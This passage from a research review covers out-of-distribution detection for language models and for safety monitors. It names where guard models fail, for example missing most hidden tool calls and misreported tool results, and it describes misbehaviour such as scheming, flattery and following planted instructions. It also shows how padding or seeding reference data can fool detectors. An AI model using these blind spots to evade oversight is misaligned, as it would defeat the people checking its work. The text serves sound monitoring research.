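Confidence looks better when accuracy is taken into account, because it mostly failed to detect new styles that the classifier could handle anyway. In the five background pairs where the classifier's accuracy fell by more than six points on the unfamiliar texts, confidence had AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.859. In the other seven, where accuracy fell less or even rose, its AUROCs were between 0.451 and 0.671. Perplexity hardly distinguished the harmful shifts from the others, with an average AUROC of 0.91 on the five and 0.86 on the seven. A company that used perplexity to choose which texts its staff should check would send them many business reviews that the film-review classifier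 had classified correctly.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Its AUROC was 0.196 on inference examples padded with the phrase "and true is true" five times, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. Someone could pad a fraudulent invoice in the same way to get it past a perplexity filter. Neither perplexity (0.535) nor confidence (0.637) did well on film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. The invoice with one unknown supplier's name involves a similarly small change.

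### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested embedding distance, which Arora and colleagues had not, and computed it from RoBERTa without training the model on the familiar texts. They used both Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the k-th nearest reference text, which doesn't assume that the reference embeddings follow a bell curve.

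Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance both separated newsgroup posts, the familiar data, perfectly from most other datasets. For example, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts, neither accepted any RTE texts. After the best kind of fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance accepted 24.8% of them. Both distances did worse without fine-tuning when the familiar and unfamiliar texts were different topics from the same news collection. Here, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.816 to 0.925 for nearest-neighbour distance.

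Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the embeddings cluster. The original model puts news articles on all topics in one cluster and other kinds of text elsewhere. Fine-tuning splits the news cluster into one cluster per known topic, which leaves room between them for unknown topics. But texts from a completely different source can also end up in those gaps, closer to the familiar texts than they were before fine-tuning.

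Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off across four background shifts and four semantic shifts. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.74 |
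| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbour, before fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Nearest neighbour, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.89 |

Perplexity and confidence keep the order that Arora and colleagues found, but the right embedding distance beats both.

Chen and colleagues saved copies of a model as it learned to judge short film reviews, to find out what information its embeddings lose during fine-tuning. They used each copy's embeddings to predict how long a text was and whether its word order had been changed. Both predictions became less accurate as training went on, and so did the detection of long film reviews as unfamiliar. The long reviews average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, so a word count would separate them almost as well as any embedding. Some of the near-perfect results on background shift probably reflect similarly simple differences.

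Training methods meant to preserve the original model's features helped only partly. At a threshold accepting 95% of familiar texts, the best of them cut the share of background shifts that Mahalanobis distance missed from 81% to 60%, compared with 30% for the original model. Chen and colleagues got a better compromise by combining the distances from the original and fine-tuned models. This requires running both models, but it seems sensible when an operator can't predict which kind of shift will occur.

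### LLaMA at four sizes

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, compared with about a hundred million for RoBERTa. They measured the distance between the embedding of a text's last token and those of familiar texts. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance separated far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) texts from familiar ones almost perfectly at every model size, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more.

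The near-OOD test used CLINC150, a collection of digital assistant requests covering 150 intents. The team treated half of the banking intents as known and half as unknown, and did the same with the travel intents. "Missed" in the table is the share of unknown requests that Mahalanobis distance accepted as known when the threshold accepted 95% of the known requests.

| Model | Banking AUROC | Banking missed | Travel AUROC | Travel missed |
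|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.896 | 57% | 0.895 | 68% |
| 13B | 0.905 | 41% | 0.942 | 49% |
| 30B | 0.895 | 47% | 0.926 | 46% |
| 65B | 0.951 | 26% | 0.959 | 18% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 23% | 0.980 | 5% |

Most of the gain from size came with the last increase, and fine-tuning the smallest model helped slightly more than making it nine times larger. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it to write out the name of the intent instead of attaching a separate classifier. In their comparison on film reviews, this method harmed detection less as training continued.

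Even with an AUROC of 0.958, a review queue can consist mostly of false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 banking requests had an unknown intent, the fine-tuned model would flag 77 of them and 495 ordinary requests, so about one flag in seven would be right.

The remaining errors involved requests with very similar meanings. The fine-tuned 7B model mistook "what is the balance on my bills" for a question about a bank balance. A large RoBERTa model, which had a banking AUROC of 0.821 after fine-tuning, confused most requests about bills with requests about bank balances.

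Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, can help companies with few records. When the team fine-tuned the 7B model on a single example of each known intent, cosine distance reached AUROCs of 0.905 on banking and 0.910 on travel. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5, no better than chance, because one example per intent doesn't show how much the embeddings vary. Cosine distance suits LLaMA because its embeddings point in fairly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between requests. RoBERTa's average was 0.999, so its embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

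### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a text's distance from general background data, and two language models allow a similar comparison of probabilities. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability of a text under the original base model by its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the familiar texts. In logarithms, this is a sum over the tokens:

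$$\log S(x)=\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or barely more probable, and the detector flags the text.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies flagging texts by the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is the probability of a text among unfamiliar texts and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is its probability among familiar ones. This ratio would give the highest possible recall at any false positive rate. Since $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, the base model's probability is used instead, on the assumption that unfamiliar requests will at least be ordinary human language. Using $p_{\text{in}}$ alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar texts are equally likely to be any string of characters, including gibberish.

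The ratio also corrects for the general difficulty of a text. Suppose the purchasing company fine-tunes a model on its invoices, and the model then receives a 100-token invoice full of product codes and a 10-token request for a poem.

| | Base model, log-probability | Fine-tuned model, log-probability | Log-perplexity, fine-tuned | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with product codes | −500 | −420 | 4.2 | −80 |
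| Request for a poem | −33 | −40 | 4.0 | +7 |

Under the fine-tuned model, the invoice has higher perplexity than the poem, and so seems stranger, because its product codes are hard for any model to predict. That difficulty lowers the invoice's log-probability both before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes it. The remaining difference reflects fine-tuning, which made the invoice more probable and the poem less probable.

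Zhang and colleagues got their most dramatic result with newsgroup posts as the familiar data and short film reviews as the unfamiliar data. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the probability of the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio gave 1.000. This contrast exaggerates the ratio's benefit because the posts are much longer than the reviews. The probability of a text falls with every token, so the posts looked less probable simply because of their length. Perplexity divides by length, which is why Arora and colleagues chose it.

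Datasets of short requests to digital assistants give a fairer test. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917 on CLINC150, from 0.912 to 0.993 on SNIPS, and from 0.960 to 0.994 on ROSTD. Using a model with 13 billion parameters made almost no difference to the ratio's scores. On CLINC150, an older method based on Mahalanobis distance, which uses the intent labels of the familiar requests, scored much higher, at 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from having 150 labels to learn from.

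The ratio does worse when unfamiliar texts don't resemble normal language. Spammers often misspell words on purpose in text messages, and the base model also gives these misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels part of the evidence. On text messages, the probability alone detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the ratio. On company email, the ratio did better, with 0.991 compared with 0.721 for the probability alone.

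The ratio also works less well on short questions, because each token adds only a little evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could detect questions outside a specialized model's subject. When they gave a mathematics model general yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130. They then let the model answer before computing the ratio, since specialized models often give absurd answers to questions outside their subject. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model did some arithmetic about states and answered "30".

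Including the answer helped, but the best way to include it varied by model. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.751 with the mathematics model and 0.131 with a legal one. The ratio for the answer alone reached 0.614 with the mathematics model and 0.888 with the legal one. An operator would need a sample of unfamiliar questions to choose between the two ratios.

The method requires token probabilities from both models, and companies that rent a closed model rarely get these. They could instead fine-tune a small open model on their past requests and use it to score new ones, since the ratio for a request doesn't depend on which model later carries it out.

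### Later tests

Yang and colleagues' February 2026 survey still relies on Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues for its account of OOD detection with language models. Experiments since those two papers mostly combine a ready-made embedding with a separate detector. *NLP-ADBench* (2024) compared 19 methods on eight datasets and found that this combination outperformed systems trained end to end. *Text-ADBench* (2025) used embeddings from large language models, also on eight datasets. Nearest-neighbour distance was best on average but not on every dataset, and neural-network detectors had no advantage over simple ones. The embedding of the final token usually worked better than an average over all tokens, which is consistent with the Pythia experiment, where averaging lost information.

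Small models remain competitive at detecting unknown intents. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) used a very small embedding model and drew boundaries around several clusters of known requests. They report the best results among the methods they compared on CLINC150 and two similar datasets. They also argue that detectors built on a classifier get worse as the number of known intents grows. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that many labels help, though the two groups may have had different detectors in mind.

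Small differences in meaning are still hard to detect with the newest models. Saghir used Qwen3-0.6B to look for ironic tweets among ordinary ones of similar length. Distance from the ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 0.435, worse than guessing, while a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.614 with the same features. In four other tasks, including spam and hate speech, switching to other models of up to 4 billion parameters almost never changed whether the distance did better or worse than guessing.

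### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues attribute failures like these to a mismatch that better scores won't remove. The scores measure unusual features or uncertainty between known labels, which often but not always coincide with a new source.

Li and colleagues first argue that the features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones at all, as with the dogs that Mahalanobis distance could barely detect (an AUROC of 0.537). To see how common this is, they took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would have no unfamiliar images to learn from. The oracle still confused some familiar and unfamiliar images, and they treat its errors as a lower bound on the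 errors of any distance computed from those features.

Mahalanobis distance does not fully use the information that the features contain. Restricting it to the most useful directions improved its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images themselves, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made other sets harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to reduce the influence of useless directions, gave little or no improvement on the newer type of network.

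A network's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the photograph is familiar. Using confidence to separate these photographs from unfamiliar images gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence. Methods that estimate uncertainty about a network's parameters don't solve this, because that uncertainty disappears with enough familiar data, even though the network could still be given a picture of a dog.

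A more accurate model of the familiar data, $p(x)$, can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, including familiar values well below 0, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left of the data describes it badly but flags the largest values, and its AUROC is about 0.92. The right quantity for detection is the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, which can't be determined from $p(x)$ alone.

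Someone also has to choose which differences matter, because the data can't determine this. Suppose half of the familiar images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign a typical dog a probability a hundred times lower than a typical cat, and flag the dog first. That ranking is useless to an operator looking for other animals. A company that buys a thousand different spare parts and ten kinds of paper would have the same problem.

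### How far this applies to language models

The claim that a model never learns the relevant features is much weaker for language models, because predicting the next word in hugely varied texts requires a model to represent topic, style and much else. LLaMA's embeddings separated far-OOD texts almost perfectly without fine-tuning, and separated unknown banking intents better at 65 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that broad pre-training on data similar to the unfamiliar inputs "softens" the problem, though their largest image network, trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5% on a hard test.

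They tested language only briefly, with two examples. In the first, they took BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another in texts of many genres, and used its confidence to try to detect sentence pairs from image captions. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of the caption pairs, which is no better than guessing. This failure is less serious than it looks, because the task and labels were the same. Arora and colleagues' classifier for the same two datasets lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on the captions, so a confident answer was usually right and escalating it would have been pointless. The second example used a different task, built from questions and Wikipedia sentences, and the 83% to 88% of pairs that BART accepted there are more plausible misses.

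Choosing among features is just as hard for language models. Chen and colleagues found that the original embeddings are better for detecting new styles and the fine-tuned ones for new topics, so the best features depend on which kind of change occurs. In Saghir's irony test, the labelled classifier found some information that the distance ranked backwards, much as Li and colleagues' oracle did with images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) selects the components of an embedding that best separate questions a document collection covers from questions it doesn't. This addresses the problem directly but requires examples of both kinds of question.

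Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio is the closest of these methods to what Li and colleagues ask for, because it estimates the missing numerator. It works better the more closely the base model's distribution over ordinary language matches the unfamiliar texts. The match is good for a poem sent to a purchasing agent and poor for deliberately misspelled spam. It is only fair for an unknown intent in a familiar domain, because the base model spreads its probability over everything people write and gives very little to requests about the balance on a bill.

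Li and colleagues also tested adding a label for "anything else" and training on examples of it. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. For the purchasing company, examples of past invoice fraud would probably help to catch similar fraud, but they would help much less with a kind of request that resembles the approved ones more than it resembles any fraud on file.

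## Novelty scores added to a safety monitor

The usual safety monitor for a language model is a guard model, a second language model trained to estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that checks users' prompts and models' responses against a list of risks. Such a monitor may miss misbehaviour unlike anything in its training data. Perplexity and embedding distance might detect that something is new, though they can't tell good behaviour from bad.

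Released guard models missed most of the harmful computer tasks in *AgentHazard* (2026), which splits each task into steps that look harmless individually. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step, and the best flagged 27% when it saw every step. Versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters all flagged 15% to 17%, so their training data probably limits them more than their size does.

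### Seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of training

Developers train released guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find misbehaviour that is certainly new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

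The training data consists of ordinary chats, some safe and some unsafe. Seven kinds of misbehaviour appear only in the test data. The assistant may comply with a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak), flatter the user extravagantly, or subtly steer the user into acting against their own interests. It may write code with security holes, or reason privately about a hidden harmful aim, which the benchmark calls scheming. The other two kinds involve tools, which are outside programs the assistant can call. In one, the assistant misuses its tools or misreports what they did, for example by reporting success after a tool returned an error. In the other, it makes an extra call that nobody requested and doesn't mention it.

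To check that the seven kinds of test conversation were new, the team gave another language model a description of each kind and had it search the data for matches. At most 7.8% of the guard models' training conversations matched any one description, and the share was below 3% for six of the seven kinds. At least 92.8% of each test set matched its own description. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so a word count would not have found them, although it would have found the long film reviews.

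A monitor succeeds on MOOD if it gives a bad conversation a score that only 1% of safe, familiar conversations exceed, whatever the reason for the high score. Success doesn't depend on whether the request was beyond the assistant's ability, and the monitor sees the conversation only after the assistant has replied. For the purchasing company, this would be like checking the agent's finished work for misconduct, which is only part of what the manager needs.

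### Adding the scores without seeing the test data

Feng and colleagues trained each guard model by fine-tuning a language model to label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. For perplexity, they fine-tuned a separate copy on the safe training conversations alone. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's internal values at the last token and measured how far these were from the values for safe training conversations. They then combined the guard's score with a novelty score:

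$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because typical Mahalanobis distances ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's raw scores were much smaller. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, a conversation at distance 100 would gain five points more than one at distance 50, which might be enough to flag a conversation that the guard scores as fairly safe. If $\lambda$ is too large, strange but harmless conversations outrank the unsafe ones that the guard already detects.

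The team chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. An operator could do the same, since it requires only data already on file. Choosing the $\lambda$ that works best on the seven new kinds would defeat the purpose of the test. When using both novelty scores, the team normalized and averaged them first.

These are the recall figures, in percent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters:

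| Bad conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe chats | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Tools misused or misreported | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
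| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without familiar chats | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe chats. Without them, the guard alone catches 31.3% of the new misbehaviour and the full combination catches 39.2%, so the gain is slightly larger than in the published averages, but detection is lower overall.

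Still, the gain is modest. When Feng and colleagues allowed the guard alone a false positive rate of 2%, its published average rose to 44.1%, nearly the same as adding both novelty scores at 1%. Adding the scores therefore improves the average about as much as allowing twice as many false alarms on ordinary conversations. The scores also help less at lower false positive rates. At 0.5%, the guard alone averaged 33.7% and no combination exceeded 36.0%. At 2%, the best combination reached 56.3%, compared with 44.1% for the guard alone.

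The averages also hide the results that matter most for agents. Every monitor missed most of the tool and code failures. With Mahalanobis distance alone, the monitor caught 8.5% of hidden tool calls, but adding perplexity lowered this to 2.2%. The combination with the best average would therefore be a worse choice for a purchasing agent, which relies on tool calls.

### Why the tool failures went unnoticed

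Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens. In a very flattering reply, many of the words are unusual, so the average perplexity is high. In one of the tool conversations, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens in that conversation are surprising, so they have little effect on the average.

To examine Mahalanobis distance, the team plotted the internal values of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling conversations also fell on it, while the tool and code failures lay further away. The team reports that Mahalanobis distance helped most with the sets furthest from the line.

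That is true only of relative gains. With this model, adding distance raised recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%. The relative gain is infinite because the baseline was zero, but the monitor still missed 96.8% of the insecure code. Recall on jailbreaks rose more in absolute terms, from 32.0% to 54.2%.

The team attributes the misses to training that never required the model to separate these cases, much as Li and colleagues did for image classifiers. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves a version of this for classifiers trained on a single domain, under idealized assumptions about training.

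But the loss of useful distinctions during guard training can't fully explain the MOOD results, because the original Gemma model should have kept those distinctions and yet did worse. Distances computed from the original model's last-token values brought the published average to only 39.4%, compared with 44.8% for the guard's own values, and recall on hidden tool calls to 1.8%, compared with 8.5%. Averaging the guard's values over all tokens gave 39.3%. Some of the useful information is apparently at the last token and appears only after safety training, but it is little help in telling whether a tool call was honest.

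Monitors trained on tool use can also fail when the setting changes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on synthetic records of agents, some of which had followed instructions planted by an attacker. On records from another benchmark, AgentDojo, these detectors had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, though one of the designs had reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. The detectors that had looked best fell behind the others once fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools seen in training, because some of them represented an unknown tool by an input that training had never adjusted.

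AlignmentCheck, a different kind of monitor, did much better, reaching 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It gives a language model the original request and a list of the agent's steps so far, and has it judge whether the newest step serves a goal other than the user's. Unlike a novelty score, it compares the action with the request, as a person would. Most of its flags would still be wrong where hijacked agents are rare. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if one session in fifty were hijacked, fewer than one in ten flags would be right under its standard rule with an open model.

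### Ensembles, prompted scores and larger models

Another way to detect novelty is to train several guard models and use the highest score any of them gives. Feng and colleagues did this with five models. The average recall was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard, because the five gave very similar scores. Models trained on the same examples can easily miss the same cases.

In another test, a model trained to follow instructions was given a set of written rules and rated from 0 to 100 how well a conversation complied with them. In a separate prompt, it estimated its own certainty. With Gemma 2 9B, the compliance rating caught 18.2% of cases on average and the certainty estimate caught 10.3%. The compliance rating caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any combination in the table, but it caught nothing with the five other models tested.

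This happened because the models occasionally gave safe conversations very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme. If 2% of safe conversations receive the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag anything while keeping the false positive rate at 1%. The certainty estimate was more useful when added to the guard, raising the guard's average recall from 38.8% to 41.2%.

Larger models generally made better guards, but they didn't always benefit more from the novelty scores. These are the published averages, in percent:

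| Base model | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0 | 41.4 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 40.8 |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that the smallest Qwen model with both scores (36.7%) matched a guard with over 20 times as many parameters (36.0%). The Gemma results are less favourable. The smallest model with both scores did worse than the 9B guard alone, and the largest gained almost nothing from the full combination. The team suspects that its training settings didn't suit the 27B model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also found that its detectors did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the less capable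 Mistral 7B. These results leave it unclear whether novelty scores would add much to a current frontier model's monitor.

More varied training data helped more than the novelty scores did. For each of seven new kinds of misbehaviour, the team trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data plus the other six kinds. Recall on the kind left out averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both novelty scores. Some of this gain came from similarities between the test sets. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on misused or misreported tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. The varied data raised recall on scheming to 81.6% but on insecure code only to 1.9%, so a developer can't rely on it to catch everything. An operator with examples of several kinds of misbehaviour can use both approaches, but should probably train on the examples before adding a novelty score.

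### Harmless conversations in Swahili

All the recall figures above are for a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations. To test unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili and left the thresholds unchanged. Because these conversations are safe, every flag is a false alarm.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged | Published average recall |
|---|---|---|
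| Guard alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Guard with prompted certainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation but only 2.7% of the conversations in a familiar language in which the assistant misused its tools or misreported the results. The purchasing manager would see flags on nearly every Portuguese bill from the regular paper supplier, but on almost none of the cases in which the agent had reported a failed payment as successful.

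Even a small share of such traffic lengthens the review queue considerably. If 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations are in Swahili, the monitor flags 98 of them and 99 of the rest, so 1% of the traffic causes about half of the false alarms. After the update with 20 samples, it flags about eight of the Swahili conversations, but Swahili speakers would still face review more than seven times as often as other users.

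Perplexity caused far fewer false alarms here, and its average recall was less than two points lower. An operator who expects new languages but can't update the detector quickly might reasonably prefer perplexity for chats, but on tool use the monitor did worse with it than with no novelty score.

### Why 20 examples were enough

So few samples can have this effect because Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the reference data vary, which a few extreme examples can greatly increase. Suppose a detector has 5,000 English reference conversations, and Swahili conversations all lie 100 standard deviations away in one direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set makes the standard deviation in that direction about 6.4 times larger, so the next Swahili conversation is only about 16 standard deviations away.

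The change also affects every other conversation that lies in that direction. One that used to be 20 standard deviations out would now be about three out and would look almost ordinary. In MOOD, the average recall stayed at 44.8%, so detecting the seven kinds of misbehaviour apparently didn't depend on that direction. But none of them was in Swahili, and the update may well have made harmful Swahili conversations harder to detect, because they share a language with the 20 approved ones.

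The guard can't be relied on to catch such conversations. Its 0% false positive rate on Swahili could mean that it correctly classified them as harmless, or that it can't process Swahili and so flagged nothing. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested released guard models on safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the dataset has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), two guards classified models' answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. They matched human labels on 70% and 64% of the Swahili cases, compared with 100% and 88% of the Korean ones. If the guard is close to guessing in a language, only the novelty score was bringing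 those conversations to a person's attention, and adding 20 harmless examples largely removes that signal.

Nearest-neighbour distance, which Feng and colleagues didn't test, might limit the damage because it doesn't assume a single bell curve, an assumption that *Rainproof* (2022) criticizes as unrealistic for text generation. It would make new conversations look familiar only if they were close to one of the 20 examples, and other unfamiliar text would stay as far away as before. It still wouldn't separate a harmful Swahili request from a harmless one with similar wording.

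Swahili is also an unusually easy kind of novelty to fix, because all the conversations differ from the reference data in the same obvious way and a few examples represent the rest. The conversations are translations of English chats, including a knock-knock joke whose pun on "orange" no longer works. Real Swahili users would probably write about other things and mix in English. New suppliers, products and tools differ from past cases in many unrelated ways, and 20 examples of one might not help with the next. MOOD has no set of harmless conversations about new tasks in a familiar language, the case a purchasing agent would meet most often.

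### Learning from the manager's decisions

In a live system, someone also has to notice that the false alarms have a common cause. Statistical tests on a safety classifier's successive outputs, like those in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), might show the operator that the traffic as a whole has changed. The manager could then check 20 Portuguese invoices and add them to the reference data, instead of approving each new one for months.

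If a tired reviewer approves a fraudulent invoice and the system adds it to the reference data, similar frauds will look more familiar. A patient fraudster could also send a few small, genuine-looking invoices first so that later ones look familiar. The company would therefore do better to require a separate, careful check before adding a case than to rely on approval alone.

Reviewing only flagged requests also gives no information about misses. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), experts label every flagged input and a small random share of the others. This random sample lets a manager estimate the misses. If the manager checks one in twenty unflagged requests and finds three unfamiliar ones, the detector has probably missed about 60. The paper's system starts by flagging everything and relaxes the threshold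 only when the labels give enough evidence that it will miss less than a chosen share of unfamiliar inputs. (The paper calls these misses false positives because "familiar" is its positive class.) *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses these labels to retrain the score. Both teams tested their systems on images. With one common image collection as the familiar data, detectors with fixed thresholds missed between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar images.

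The guarantee holds only while the kinds of unfamiliar input stay the same, and it depends on experts labelling enough of them, which takes a lot of reading when they are rare. With a limit of 5%, 95% confidence and 100 possible thresholds, Vishwakarma and colleagues' formula requires about 15,500 labelled unfamiliar inputs before the system can stop flagging everything. If one request in a hundred is unfamiliar, the manager would have to read about 1.5 million requests first. A company could settle for a rougher estimate and still check a random sample of unflagged requests, but when misses are rare, a small sample will often contain none.

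## Semantic entropy on questions that a model answers wrongly

Unlike embedding distance, semantic entropy needs no reference texts. It compares a model's repeated answers to the same question, on the theory that the answers will vary if the model doesn't have the right one.

The experiments in this section test whether a task is beyond the model's competence rather than whether its text is unusual. A score succeeds if it ranks questions the model answered wrongly above questions it answered correctly.

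### From ten answers to one number

Suppose the purchasing agent has to work out the amount due on the invoice with the volume rebate. A program asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording of the model's answers, and gets answers such as "€950" and "The amount due is €950".

The program then sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. A second language model checks this, and it is given the question along with each answer because "€950" alone doesn't state anything. "€950, due on Friday" entails "€950", but "€950" doesn't entail anything about Friday, so these two answers go into separate groups.

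Finally, the program takes the entropy over the groups. If $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$,

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

| How the ten answers split | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | $-1 \ln 1$ | 0 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.179 + 0.322 | 0.50 |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |
| All different | $\ln 10$ | 2.30 |

The formula does not depend on which group is right. An 8/2 split scores 0.50 whether the eight answers or the two are correct. If the model leaves out the rebate all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

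Ten samples can also miss variation in a model's answers. A model that gives a particular wrong amount 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

The score described above counts answers, so it works with any model that an operator can prompt. A second version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this version with a question about the capital of France. A model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three different answers. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If eight of ten samples from this model happened to mean Paris and two London, the counting version would give 0.50. The weighted version is less affected by chance in sampling, but it requires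 token probabilities.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

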